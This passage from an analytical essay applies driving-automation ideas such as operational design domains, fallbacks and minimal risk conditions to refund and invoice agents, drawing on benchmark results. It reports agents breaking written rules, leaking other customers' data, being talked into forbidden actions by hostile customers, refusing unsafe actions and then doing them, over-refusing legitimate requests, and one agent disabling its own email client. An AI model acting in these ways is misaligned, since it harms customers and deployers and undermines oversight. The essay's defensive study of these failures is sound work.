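The invoice agent most resembles the agents tested on business software. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has published several such tests. One of them, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), fills a Salesforce system with tens of thousands of invented records and sets 19 kinds of task in customer service, sales and price quotation. About two-thirds of the experienced professionals who tried the system rated its data realistic or highly realistic.

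The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the whole request came in one message, but about 35% when a simulated customer gave information gradually and the agent had to ask for the rest. On workflow execution, which means applying set rules and taking the action that follows, the best agents succeeded more than 83% of the time with single-message requests.

These models are more than a year old and their scores are out of date, but the gaps between the scores are relevant to the two agents. A data-entry agent receives a complete invoice, whereas a refund agent has to get the facts from a customer. On this test, agents scored about 23 points lower when they had to converse.

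Unless instructed to protect confidential information, the agents also almost never refused to reveal another customer's details or internal company information. Adding instructions helped, but often made the agents complete fewer tasks. This is a problem for the refund agent, which talks to strangers while connected to the shop's records, but not for the invoice agent, which talks to no one.

Scores on a newer Salesforce test are higher, though they are not comparable with those from 2025. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of tasks. An agent passes a task only if it meets every applicable check, such as taking the right actions in the right order and leaving protected records alone. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the suite, with 97 tasks for five agents with set roles, such as customer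 service and field service. One forbidden action fails the whole task.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents more broadly, on tasks that span several simulated applications, such as email, calendars and customer records. The tasks draw on workflows that companies build with Zapier, a service that connects business applications. The agent must work out how to operate each application and follow a policy document.

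Artificial Analysis ran 657 of these tasks and scored each agent on the share of objectives it completed without breaking a business rule. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the best score in July was 48.6%, and every model broke rules, at rates between 0.46 and 1.26 violations per task. By 29 November the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard was 79.3%. That model completed about 94% of the objectives, but the score excludes those it completed while breaking a rule. If an agent posted the right invoice but also overwrote another supplier's bank details, the invoice would count toward the 94% but not the 79.3%.

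In July the finance tasks were the hardest, with agents completing about a third of their objectives, compared with about 60% in support and operations. The invoice agent can still have the easier job, because it has one form, one list of suppliers and one ledger, whereas the AutomationBench agents had to find their way through many applications, some of which held irrelevant or misleading records. The result suggests that the invoice agent's job is easy only because its deployer has removed most of what makes finance hard.

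### From simulated customers to live ones

All of these scores come from simulations, and a simulated customer may be easier or harder to deal with than a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how simulated customers differ from human ones on the 165 original τ-bench tasks.

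Human annotators for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found its simulated customers much more reliable in the telecom tasks, where the tools limit what a customer can do. The refund agent's real customers face no such limits, so a shop that wants to know how its agent will cope would learn more from a sample of its own past conversations.

Companies that run support agents usually prefer a different figure, the share of cases that the agent closes without a person. Karpathy's 80% for call centres was a figure of this kind, though it was a forecast. The share is useful for planning staff numbers but is a poor measure of quality, because an agent can raise it by refunding everybody or by wrongly refusing customers who then give up. The company that publishes the figure has usually built or bought the agent, and only that company can see which cases were closed correctly. To judge the agent, an outsider would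 also need to know how many customers came back with the same problem and what a clerk found when checking a random sample of closed cases.

### A pass mark instead of a licence

The critics' point about driving licences misses J3016, but it raises a fair question: how would anyone know that an agent is competent?

A driving licence works because people generalise, so someone who can park, join a motorway and react to a child near the kerb can probably manage most other roads. Language models generalise less dependably between jobs that look alike. The best models complete about 85% of shop tasks and about half of the banking tasks, so a bank would learn very little from a general licence for customer-service agents. A pass mark for one job is more promising, because the job limits what the examiner has to test.

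The error rate of trained clerks is a natural pass mark for a data-entry agent. A company could take past invoices with known correct records, have clerks and the agent enter them separately, and deploy the agent only if it made no more mistakes than the clerks. Most benchmarks do not help with this comparison because their scores mainly rank models against one another.

The test would have to be larger than many benchmarks. Suppose the clerks make a mistake in one invoice out of 100. To be 95% confident that the agent does better, the company would need to see it process about 300 invoices without an error, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At the same confidence level, an agent with a perfect score on the 26 verified airline tasks could still have an error rate as high as about 11%.

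Matching the clerks' error rate might still not be enough. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague often notices, but an agent that misreads a supplier's new layout will misread every invoice from that supplier until somebody checks. The company should also give larger errors more weight, so that a wrong payment of £50,000 counts for more than a small one. A refund agent would also need testing with dishonest customers, which ordinary reliability tests leave out. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, did not test adversarial attacks.

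Industries where failure kills people set numerical limits on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They propose that a company could similarly require minimum scores of its own choosing for consistency and predictability before it moved a customer-service agent from a trial into live use. They argue that the minimums should be higher for more independent agents, because an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work but a bad replacement for that person. Liu and colleagues attach controls such as outside validation to their highest risk tier, but their rubric measures how much damage an agent could do, not how often it makes mistakes.

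A pass mark is easier to set for the invoice agent, because two clerks will nearly always agree on whether the number in the record matches the number on the page. Refunds leave more room for judgement. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite their customers' instructions repeatedly until each task had only one correct outcome, and Yano and colleagues still found invalid tasks two years later. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a small ambiguity in a policy can determine whether a test counts an agent's work as a success. Before setting a pass mark for refunds, a shop would have to find out how often its own clerks agree, because an agent cannot match a standard that the clerks do not share.

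## Operational design domain

A pass mark for a refund agent means little until the shop has decided which cases the agent will handle. Carmakers make the equivalent decision when they set a feature's operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and along one prescribed route.

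A feature has one domain, which sets limits on many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The port truck is outside its domain at night, even on the right road. The maker sets these limits separately from the division of work between person and system. Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor and enforce their own limits, but SAE International does not expect this of Level 1 and Level 2 features, which a driver supervises.

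Monitoring the limits still leaves some room for judgement. SAE International describes a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by other means, such as following the car in front, but if they fade for longer, it prompts the person to take over. A refund agent needs similar flexibility. If a customer asks about tomorrow's weather between two messages about a broken kettle, the agent has no reason to drop her case.

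### Domains outside the car

Machines other than road vehicles also have operational design domains. A warehouse robot that runs only on a mapped floor has one, whether or not its maker uses the term, and so does a driverless metro train on a fenced line. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, warn against reducing the domain to a map boundary and basic weather conditions. Their checklist also includes how road users customarily negotiate with one another, differences between countries, the reliability of communications, how current the map data is, and which rare events the system should be able to handle.

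Much of that checklist has a counterpart in a shop. Consumer law differs between countries, delivery records can be out of date just as maps can, and a rare event might be a return by someone who received the goods as a gift.

Software for regulated industries already uses a similar idea. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats any advice beyond a feature's declared functional scope as a failure to test for. Its example is an assistant on a clinical research platform, meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a correct answer could breach regulations.

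*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents built on language models from self-driving cars and chess engines by their general-purpose capabilities. A shop's assistant might well know the answer to a question outside its domain. This is an important difference from a car, which tends to drive badly outside its domain, something the system can sometimes detect. An agent may do the work well there, so its performance gives no warning. A carmaker extends a domain by adding conditions that the car can handle, while a shop has to create one by restricting what the model could otherwise do.

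### A specification for the refund agent

The shop's specification might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Limit | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Signed in to the account that placed the order | Software |
| Language | English or French | Software if she picks a language on a form, judgement if she then writes in another |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., when staff are on duty to take difficult cases | Software |
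| Order type | Goods the shop sold itself, excluding gift cards | Software |
| Amount | £100 per order, £300 per customer per year, £5,000 per day for all customers | Software |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | Software |
| Tools | Look up an order, issue a refund, pass a case to staff | Software |
| Account permissions | Read this customer's orders and record refunds on them, with no access to passwords, addresses or other customers | Software |
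| Delivery data | Updated within the past hour | Software |
| Subject | The customer is asking for a refund | Judgement |
| Reason | Damaged, faulty, wrong or unwanted goods, but not injuries or legal claims | Judgement |

The software limits work like a geofence, a map boundary that a driverless vehicle will not cross. A payment system can refuse any refund over £100 without interpreting the conversation. The judged limits depend on what the customer means. "I want my money back" is clear, but "this kettle is a joke" could be a complaint, a review or a request for a refund.

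*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) formally states the problem of judging scope as deciding whether a request *x* is in an agent's scope *S*, so that the agent either handles the request or rejects or reroutes it. (SAE here stands for sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, not SAE International.) The paper treats the decision as spotting requests that depart from the usual pattern. That approach should work best on requests that look unusual and worst on out-of-scope requests that look ordinary.

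Leaving the domain is different from breaking the shop's policy. A customer who asks for a refund two months after delivery is inside the domain, and the agent should apply the policy and decline. A customer who asks for £150 is outside it even if the policy plainly entitles her to the money, so the agent should pass her to staff.

Customer service involves both kinds of case. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes 132 customer-service cases. In 71 the agent must approve or refuse by rule, in 34 it must escalate, in 12 it must correct a customer who misremembers a fact, and in 10 it must verify the customer's identity. In the other five, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing, so a case can cross the boundary during the conversation. The researchers wrote these cases by hand, so the proportions do not show how often each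 kind occurs in a real shop.

The judged limits can fail while every software limit holds. Suppose a customer writes that her £40 kettle leaked and scalded her hand, and asks for a refund. She is signed in, the order is genuine and the amount is small. The case goes to a person, who might then stop the shop selling the kettle, only if the agent reads her message correctly. If the agent overlooks the injury, it pays a refund that is within the software limits, and nobody learns that the kettles are dangerous.

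Because every condition has to hold, errors also accumulate across the limits that the agent has to judge. If the agent judges language, subject and reason correctly 98% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 94% of the time (0.98³). A working software limit adds no such error, so the shop gains by replacing the agent's judgements with software checks. For example, it could add a box to the refund form for customers to tick if anyone was hurt.

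### Rules that software can enforce

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how far this can go in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They examined the rules for three test agents and classified each rule by whether ordinary program code could enforce it:

| Agent | Rules that code could enforce | Total rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 | 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 | 18 |
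| Medical records assistant | 34 | 57 |

Overall, code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Simple measures were enough for 88 of the 93. The most common was to check a tool's inputs against the database before the tool runs. For example, an airline agent could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against this was only in the agent's instructions and the cancellation tool did not check.

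The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, not inventing information, following steps in a set order, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to decide what counts as asking. The researchers suggest that a company could block compensation until the customer types the exact word. Code could enforce that, but it would fail every customer who asked in other words.

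The 74% is a share of rules, so it is weak evidence of how many cases go wrong or how much harm they do. A language model also wrote the medical records rules, because the original test had none. The airline figure is the most relevant to a refund agent, and even there nine of the 51 rules were left to the model.

Agents often broke enforceable rules that were written only into their instructions. GPT-5 broke at least one such rule in 20% of the airline tasks, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%. A medical records agent running on GPT-5 broke one in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate it. When code enforced the rules, the agents could not break them, and they did not complete fewer tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, though the airline difference was not statistically significant. When an action was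 blocked, the agent received an explanation and could often find a permitted alternative.

A check can fail if the information it uses is wrong. In the airline test, the researchers added a field for the passenger's identity to the cancellation tool, so that code could confirm that the passenger owned the ticket. But the agent fills in that field, so a stranger who supplies another passenger's details could pass the check unless something else has verified the identity. For this reason, the refund specification takes the customer's identity from her login.

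### Whether agents keep to their purpose

The judged limits depend on whether a language model can stick to its assigned job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with instructions for 21 agents, including agents for a human-resources department, a bank and medical appointment scheduling. The instructions stated each agent's role, what it should and should not do, and how to reply to anything else.

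Each agent then received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 factual exam questions that had nothing to do with it. The researchers also had a language model reword the exam questions to resemble the agent's normal business while still asking for the same information. A good agent accepts the first group and refuses both versions of the exam questions. The English results for eight of the models, in percent, were:

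| Model | Accepted questions within its purpose | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
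| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Two of the leading commercial models kept to their purpose almost every time, but GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised questions. The smaller and openly available models, which a shop trying to save money might choose, did much worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

Later models may do better, but a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses keep to their assigned targets. Models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they stayed within those targets.

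A single lapse also made further lapses more likely. After a model answered a disguised question, Lei and colleagues asked it more questions in the same conversation. As the human-resources agent, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at the start but only 3% after one lapse. Qwen-3 (30B)'s refusal rate fell less, from 95% to 70%. A shop could reduce this problem by judging each new request separately from the rest of the conversation.

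Reminding the model of its instructions after each message helped some agents a great deal. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 57%. An agent that refuses more than four in ten legitimate questions is too restrictive, even if it keeps to its domain.

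These tests cover questions rather than actions. When a shop's agent with three tools answers a customer's history question, it costs the shop almost nothing and gives the agent no new way to spend the shop's money. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that misses obviously off-topic questions cannot be trusted with subtler rules, but that does not follow for this agent. Their argument is better suited to a bank or a hospital, where an answer can do harm.

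Tests of what agents say may also make them look safer than they are. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), some agents refused an unsafe action, then carried it out later in the same interaction. At least one model acted consistently with what it said, so the problem is not inherent in language models.

A small test suggests that agents recognise harmful requests more easily than requests outside their scope. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that received ten questions outside its scope. The agent seldom recognised that it could not handle the kind of molecule in question, and the model grading its answers still rated them clear and relevant. Yet the agent refused both requests that stated a harmful purpose. A likely explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests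 of every kind, whereas only the deployer's instructions define a particular agent's scope.

### Customers who try to cross the boundary

Some limits on driving automation also require judgment, since software has to decide whether the lane lines are clear enough. But a customer may well try to disguise a forbidden request as an allowed one, while fog involves no intent to deceive. None of SAE International's five examples of a domain mentions anyone's intentions. A reader who commented on Koopman and Fratrik's checklist noticed a similar gap and suggested adding a threat assessment.

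*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents in a simulated shop handle customers who want something the shop's policy forbids and keep trying after a refusal. The agent has 33 tools and a written copy of the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer and can't see the policy or the tools. When the attempts run out, the customer asks for something the policy allows, if the case includes such an option.

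The agent fails if it uses a forbidden tool or if the database ends up in any state other than the correct one. An agent that resists the manipulation but then refuses the legitimate request also fails, so the failure rates include some cases in which the shop lost nothing. The researchers also tried adding two kinds of check before each change to the database, one written in code and one made by a second language model. These are the failure rates, in percent:

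| Model | No added checks | Checks in code | Checks by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 27.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5 | 30.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 35.3 |

The checks in code lowered the failure rate by about eight percentage points on average, and by less than two for Claude Opus 4.8. Code eliminated violations altogether in the Carnegie Mellon study, but that study counted only violations of rules that code can enforce, whereas Hashemi Rad and colleagues counted every failure. Their checks used the proposed action, the database and earlier look-ups, but not the conversation, so they could miss a violation that was evident only from what the customer had said. A check that blocks actions also cannot make an agent complete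 a legitimate request.

Without added checks, the average failure rate across the six models was 56% when the conversation had begun with an unrelated, legitimate request, compared with 39% otherwise. Resending the policy to the agent before the forbidden request made almost no difference for the two models on which the researchers tried it. This is another reason to assess each request separately.

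Every customer in the test was hostile, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary customers. The test also covers only 17 kinds of scenario in one imaginary shop. Even so, current models given a written policy, much as the refund agent would be, failed in more than a quarter of the conversations.

The best-documented real case is at Meta. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked 20,225 accounts, some of them high-profile, through an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that the incident affected about 34,000 users in all. Meta dated the incident to 17 April and identified the flaw on 31 May, so the attackers may have had more than six weeks to exploit it.

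According to Meta, the tool worked as intended, but separate code failed to verify that the person asking was connected to the account. Meta has an obvious interest in that explanation. If it is right, the missing safeguard was an ordinary software limit, and better judgement by the model would have been a poor substitute for it. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were still protected. Restricting the tool to its assigned purpose would not have prevented the attack, because that purpose was to help people back into their accounts.

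### What hard limits can and cannot cap

Someone who thinks the differences from driving are overstated can reply that hard limits cap the loss whatever a customer writes. Under the specification above, even an agent that believed every lie could pay out no more than £5,000 a day. Refunds go only to the card that paid, so a thief could not collect money for a stranger's order. At most, she could get back what she had spent and keep the goods.

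These caps do not prevent misuse of permitted actions. A customer who falsely claims her kettle arrived broken satisfies every software limit. Human staff often believe the same lie, so the shop already tolerates some fraud. If 2% of 10,000 refund requests a year were dishonest, and the agent wrongly paid a third of them at an average of £40, the shop would lose about £2,700. It could compare that sum with the cost of having staff handle the requests.

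The comparison with human staff is less reassuring once customers find a flaw they can exploit. As Android Authority points out, a support worker might approve one fraudulent account recovery by mistake, whereas an automated system could repeat the mistake at any hour for anyone who discovers the flaw. The £5,000 daily ceiling limits the damage, but dishonest customers could use it up by mid-morning and leave honest ones waiting for staff. The annual limit for each customer makes that harder, except for someone with many accounts.

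Caps also work better for financial losses than for other kinds of harm. Giving one home address to the wrong person might be enough to get someone hurt, so the only adequate limit is to deny the refund agent access to addresses, as the specification does.

Limits on tools also don't restrict what the agent says. In 2024, Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled, a case that *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* cites as a warning. A refund agent with a £100 limit could still promise someone £500. The shop could reduce this risk by having software, rather than the model, supply the wording for amounts and decisions.

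### Conditions for using the concept

The definition of an operational design domain applies to an agent confined to a set workflow without much change. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds sets the limits, as a manufacturer does for a vehicle, and every condition has to hold. The same specification works whether or not a clerk approves each refund, so the shop could start with approvals and drop them later without redefining the domain.

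SAE International's expectation that a feature will enforce its own limits is harder to meet. The shop can meet it for limits enforced by code outside the model, as long as that code does not rely on the customer's own claims for the facts it checks. For limits that the model has to judge, the shop needs a measured error rate that includes customers who try to get round them. If that rate is too high, the shop can remove tools until a misjudgement can do little harm, or have a person supervise. An agent whose limits exist only in its instructions is most like the driving features that a driver has to watch.

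A specification for an open-ended agent would contain less. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety, and only five had rules for the whole agent that were precise enough to verify. All five tested domain-specific agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had such rules. Software can still limit where an agent works, much like a geofence, by confining a coding agent to one folder and cutting it off from the internet. But its user may ask for anything inside that folder, so the rows for subject and reason would be blank.

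## Fallback and the minimal risk condition

A specification tells the shop which cases the refund agent should not handle, but not what happens to those cases next. Carmakers face the same question about a car that is already moving. SAE International divides the answer into three functions:

- Normal performance, in which the feature does the whole driving task inside its domain with nothing broken.
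- Fallback, the response once the feature can no longer do that.
- Reaching a minimal risk condition, which means bringing the vehicle to a stable stop.

A fallback does not always end in a minimal risk condition. When a Level 3 traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene and prompts its user to take over, she may steer round it and drive on. The fallback then involves no minimal risk condition, because the car had no need to stop. When a part fails in a Level 4 taxi, the taxi turns on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and calls for help, so its fallback does end in a minimal risk condition.

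The best place to stop depends on the circumstances. A vehicle might stop in its lane, move out of traffic first, or return to its depot, and it may briefly operate outside its domain during the fallback. The designer has to compare the risks of continuing, pulling over and stopping on the spot.

A Level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition only while its driving system still works. If the system's computer loses all power, for example, it cannot pull the car over. Some vehicles therefore have a failure mitigation strategy, a function separate from the driving system that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop wherever it is. This function also stops the vehicle if a Level 3 user ignores a request to take over for too long. SAE International leaves it outside the levels because it acts only after the driving system has disengaged or broken down.

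Agents need both fallback and failure mitigation. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can still pass the case to staff, which is a fallback. If the language model goes offline halfway through a case, the agent cannot pass it on. A separate program would have to find cases that have not moved for, say, 15 minutes and put them in the staff queue. That program must not depend on the model, just as a car's failure mitigation does not depend on its driving system.

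### If nobody answers

In Level 4 driving automation, the system performs the fallback, rather than a person as in Level 3. A Level 4 motorway feature may still prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over near the exit, but if she is asleep, the car reaches a minimal risk condition without her.

This suggests a test for an agent's handoffs: what happens if nobody answers?

| Handoff | If nobody answers | Closest level |
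|---|---|---|
| The refund agent puts a disputed case in a queue and does nothing more | The customer waits and no money moves | Level 4 |
| An hour before a scheduled payment, the invoice agent warns a clerk that the supplier's bank details have changed | The money may go to a fraudster | Level 3 |
| The invoice agent sends the same warning and removes the invoice from the payment run | The supplier gets paid late | Level 4 |
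| The refund agent asks for approval and treats an hour's silence as consent | The refund goes out unchecked | None, because there is no fallback |

The two invoice designs use the same model and the same warning, and differ only in what happens by default, which a company could change in an afternoon. To turn a Level 3 feature into a Level 4 one, a carmaker would have to make the car able to reach a safe stop by itself every time. A safe default is often easier to arrange for an agent than for a car, so the reply that the differences from driving are overstated does not go far enough here.

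However, a queue is safe only for cases that can wait. If a bank customer reports a stolen card at midnight and the agent leaves the report for the morning, the thief has all night to spend her money. The agent would have to block the card first and then queue the case. Queues also fill up. If the agent passes on 200 cases a day and staff can handle 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after a month even an ordinary refund is badly late. A design that resembles Level 4 in its first week could become more like Level 3 even if nobody changes the agent.

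### What "stopped" means in software

A parked car has no half-finished manoeuvre for the next driver to misunderstand. An agent can stop and leave exactly that.

Suppose a shop runs the refund agent, and a customer returns a coffee machine that was part of a larger order. The agent refunds $120 to her card, but it fails to record the refund in her customer record and stops. When a scheduled job reopens the unfinished case, the agent looks up the order, finds no refund recorded and refunds another $120.

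The software limits in the specification might not catch this. A payment service that refuses to refund more than the customer paid would allow it, because the order cost more than $240. A yearly limit would also miss it if the software adds up refunds from the same incomplete record.

Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If the payment service does not reply in time, the request may have been lost, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be waiting to run. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how nine recent models deal with this. Li gave them office tasks on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and made chosen requests fail in set ways. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so Li could count duplicates regardless of what the agents reported.

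In the classic case, where an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs because they checked before trying again. When the request was delayed instead, they duplicated it in 56% of runs because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original went through.

Better checking cannot solve this, as Li proves with a short argument. Imagine two situations after a payment request times out. In one, the request has vanished. In the other, it will run after a delay δ. Until it runs and shows up in the records, every look-up gives the same answer in both situations, so the agent has to behave the same way in both. If the request has vanished, the only way to finish the job is to pay again. An agent that always finishes within a time *T* will therefore also pay again in the other situation, and the customer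 gets two payments whenever

δ > *T* + λ

where λ is how far the records lag behind events.

The agent can avoid this problem if somebody guarantees a maximum delay, because it can then wait that long, plus the lag, and check once. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, software that made agents wait two minutes before checking produced the right result, with no duplicates, in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84% of runs. Waiting doesn't solve the whole problem, but it is a real advantage that agents have over cars, since a refund can usually wait an hour and a decision in a car at speed cannot.

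### Blocking the second payment

The best-established remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service sees the same label again, it returns the earlier result and does not repeat the action. In Li's simulation, most tools that could create duplicates did not accept keys at first. Li then added keys to all of them. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

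| What went wrong | Keys on few tools | Keys on every tool |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the confirmation was lost | 9 | 4 |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 21 | 6 |
| The request ran late | 61 | 9 |
| Half of a batch ran before the connection failed | 25 | 0 |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74 | 7 |

Agents used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates after late requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. Agents that reused the original key created no duplicates. Li's billing service also treated refunds as safe to repeat, with or without a key, and a shop would need to find out whether its own payment service does the same.

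The choice of key affects which repeat refunds are blocked. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework that builds the key from selected inputs and, by default, recognises duplicates for 24 hours. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes a time period in the key. Either approach would prevent a second $120 refund if the agent tried again within minutes, but not if a job reopened the case the next week. The shop could instead build the key from only the order number and the returned item, as long as the payment service stored the key for long enough. A second item from the same order would have a different key, so it could still be refunded.

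Mansoor and colleagues' software also checks whether an action has succeeded before retrying it, which helps with services that do not accept keys. They acknowledge that a small window for duplicates remains.

Many programs automatically resend a failed request without telling the model, which can make matters worse. Adding these automatic retries to Li's simulation cut the share of runs with the right result and no duplicates from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated the action before the model could check anything.

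A shop can also use a holding state. The agent first saves "refund of $120 pending" in the customer's record, with the key, and only then pays. If the save fails, no money has moved. If a later step fails, the next run finds the pending entry and uses the key to check the refund's status with the payment service. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) lets software release such a reservation only on proof that the action was aborted, and never because a reply is late.

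For an agent, a pending entry is the closest thing to a minimal risk condition. The agent has stopped, and whoever picks up the case can see how far it got. But under this rule, the customer may wait a long time for her money while the shop looks for proof.

### Repairing what has already happened

If the second $120 has already been paid, the shop needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the earlier one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, traces the idea to sagas, long transactions that pair each step with an action to reverse it. Its software only records what compensation would be needed. Carrying it out is a new operation that requires separate permission, which seems wise when the agent has just paid the wrong amount.

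Compensation rarely restores the original position. The shop could charge the customer's card for the extra $120, but she may have spent the money or object to the charge. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

Researchers have paid little attention to repair. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's changes. The survey counted publications, so commercial products may do better, but a deployer can't assume an agent has an undo function.

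Some actions cannot be undone. A company can apologise for an email, but it cannot make the recipient forget it. If the email contained another customer's address, the apology does nothing for that customer. A company could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel them, but the action is reversible only during those ten minutes.

Agents do not seem to take extra care with irreversible actions. In Li's simulation, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks that the agent should sometimes decline. The models were no better at declining when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Three models attempted a bank transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because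 the simulated account held too little money.

The order of the steps can matter as much as the decision to stop. In another task from the same study, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent that stops at that point leaves the customer without a flight, whereas one that stopped before cancelling would have left her booking intact. The refund agent's deployer can put every check before the payment, but the user of an open-ended agent leaves the order of steps to the model.

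A badly chosen fallback can also do damage. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had no tool for deleting an email containing a secret. It disabled its own email client instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agent lost the ability to do its job and did not protect the information.

### Effects that outlast the stop

Critics of the comparison with driving say that an agent's errors spread through connected software, while a car's errors affect only the area around it. If so, stopping an agent would be a poor equivalent of stopping a car.

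This objection relies on a stricter definition of a minimal risk condition than SAE International's. The stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A taxi that knocks over a signpost and then parks has reached a minimal risk condition, even though somebody still has to replace the post. A parked taxi may also cause harm by blocking a lane while it waits for advice.

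Even so, the objection rests on a real difference. The damage to the signpost does not grow, but a wrong invoice can do more harm after the invoice agent has stopped. Without any further action by the agent, the payment system pays the invoice on Friday, the quarterly accounts include it, and a colleague may assume last month's price is correct for the next order.

How much this matters depends on how soon something else acts on the record. If payments go out weekly, the company has several days to stop them. The invoice agent's fallback should then halt the agent and hold every record the agent has posted since the last reliable check. To make this possible, each record must be labeled with the run that created it. *Always-On Agents* similarly recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that one bad record leads to a limited list of things to repair.

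The objection is therefore weak for an agent whose output is held before anyone uses it. It is stronger for one whose actions take effect outside the company at once, such as an agent that emails customers. It is strongest for a general coding agent, because nobody can list in advance every program that will come to depend on its code.

### Errors that nobody notices

Keys, queues and holding states help only after something has gone visibly wrong. SAE International expects driving automation features at Level 3 and above to monitor their own performance. At Level 3, the user must also notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, but is not expected to notice missing glass in a wing mirror. A feature that misjudges the road without detecting any fault will not start a fallback.

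The same goes for a wrong invoice that the agent does not flag. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and gets 1% wrong. If it flags 60% of its errors for a clerk, the numbers are:

- 100 wrong invoices
- 60 that the agent flags
- 40 that go into the accounts unnoticed

A clerk who checks a random 5% of the unflagged invoices looks at about 500 of them and finds, on average, two of the 40 errors. On about one day in eight, she finds none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%). Over 20 working days, she would check nearly 10,000 invoices, find about 40 errors and miss about 760.

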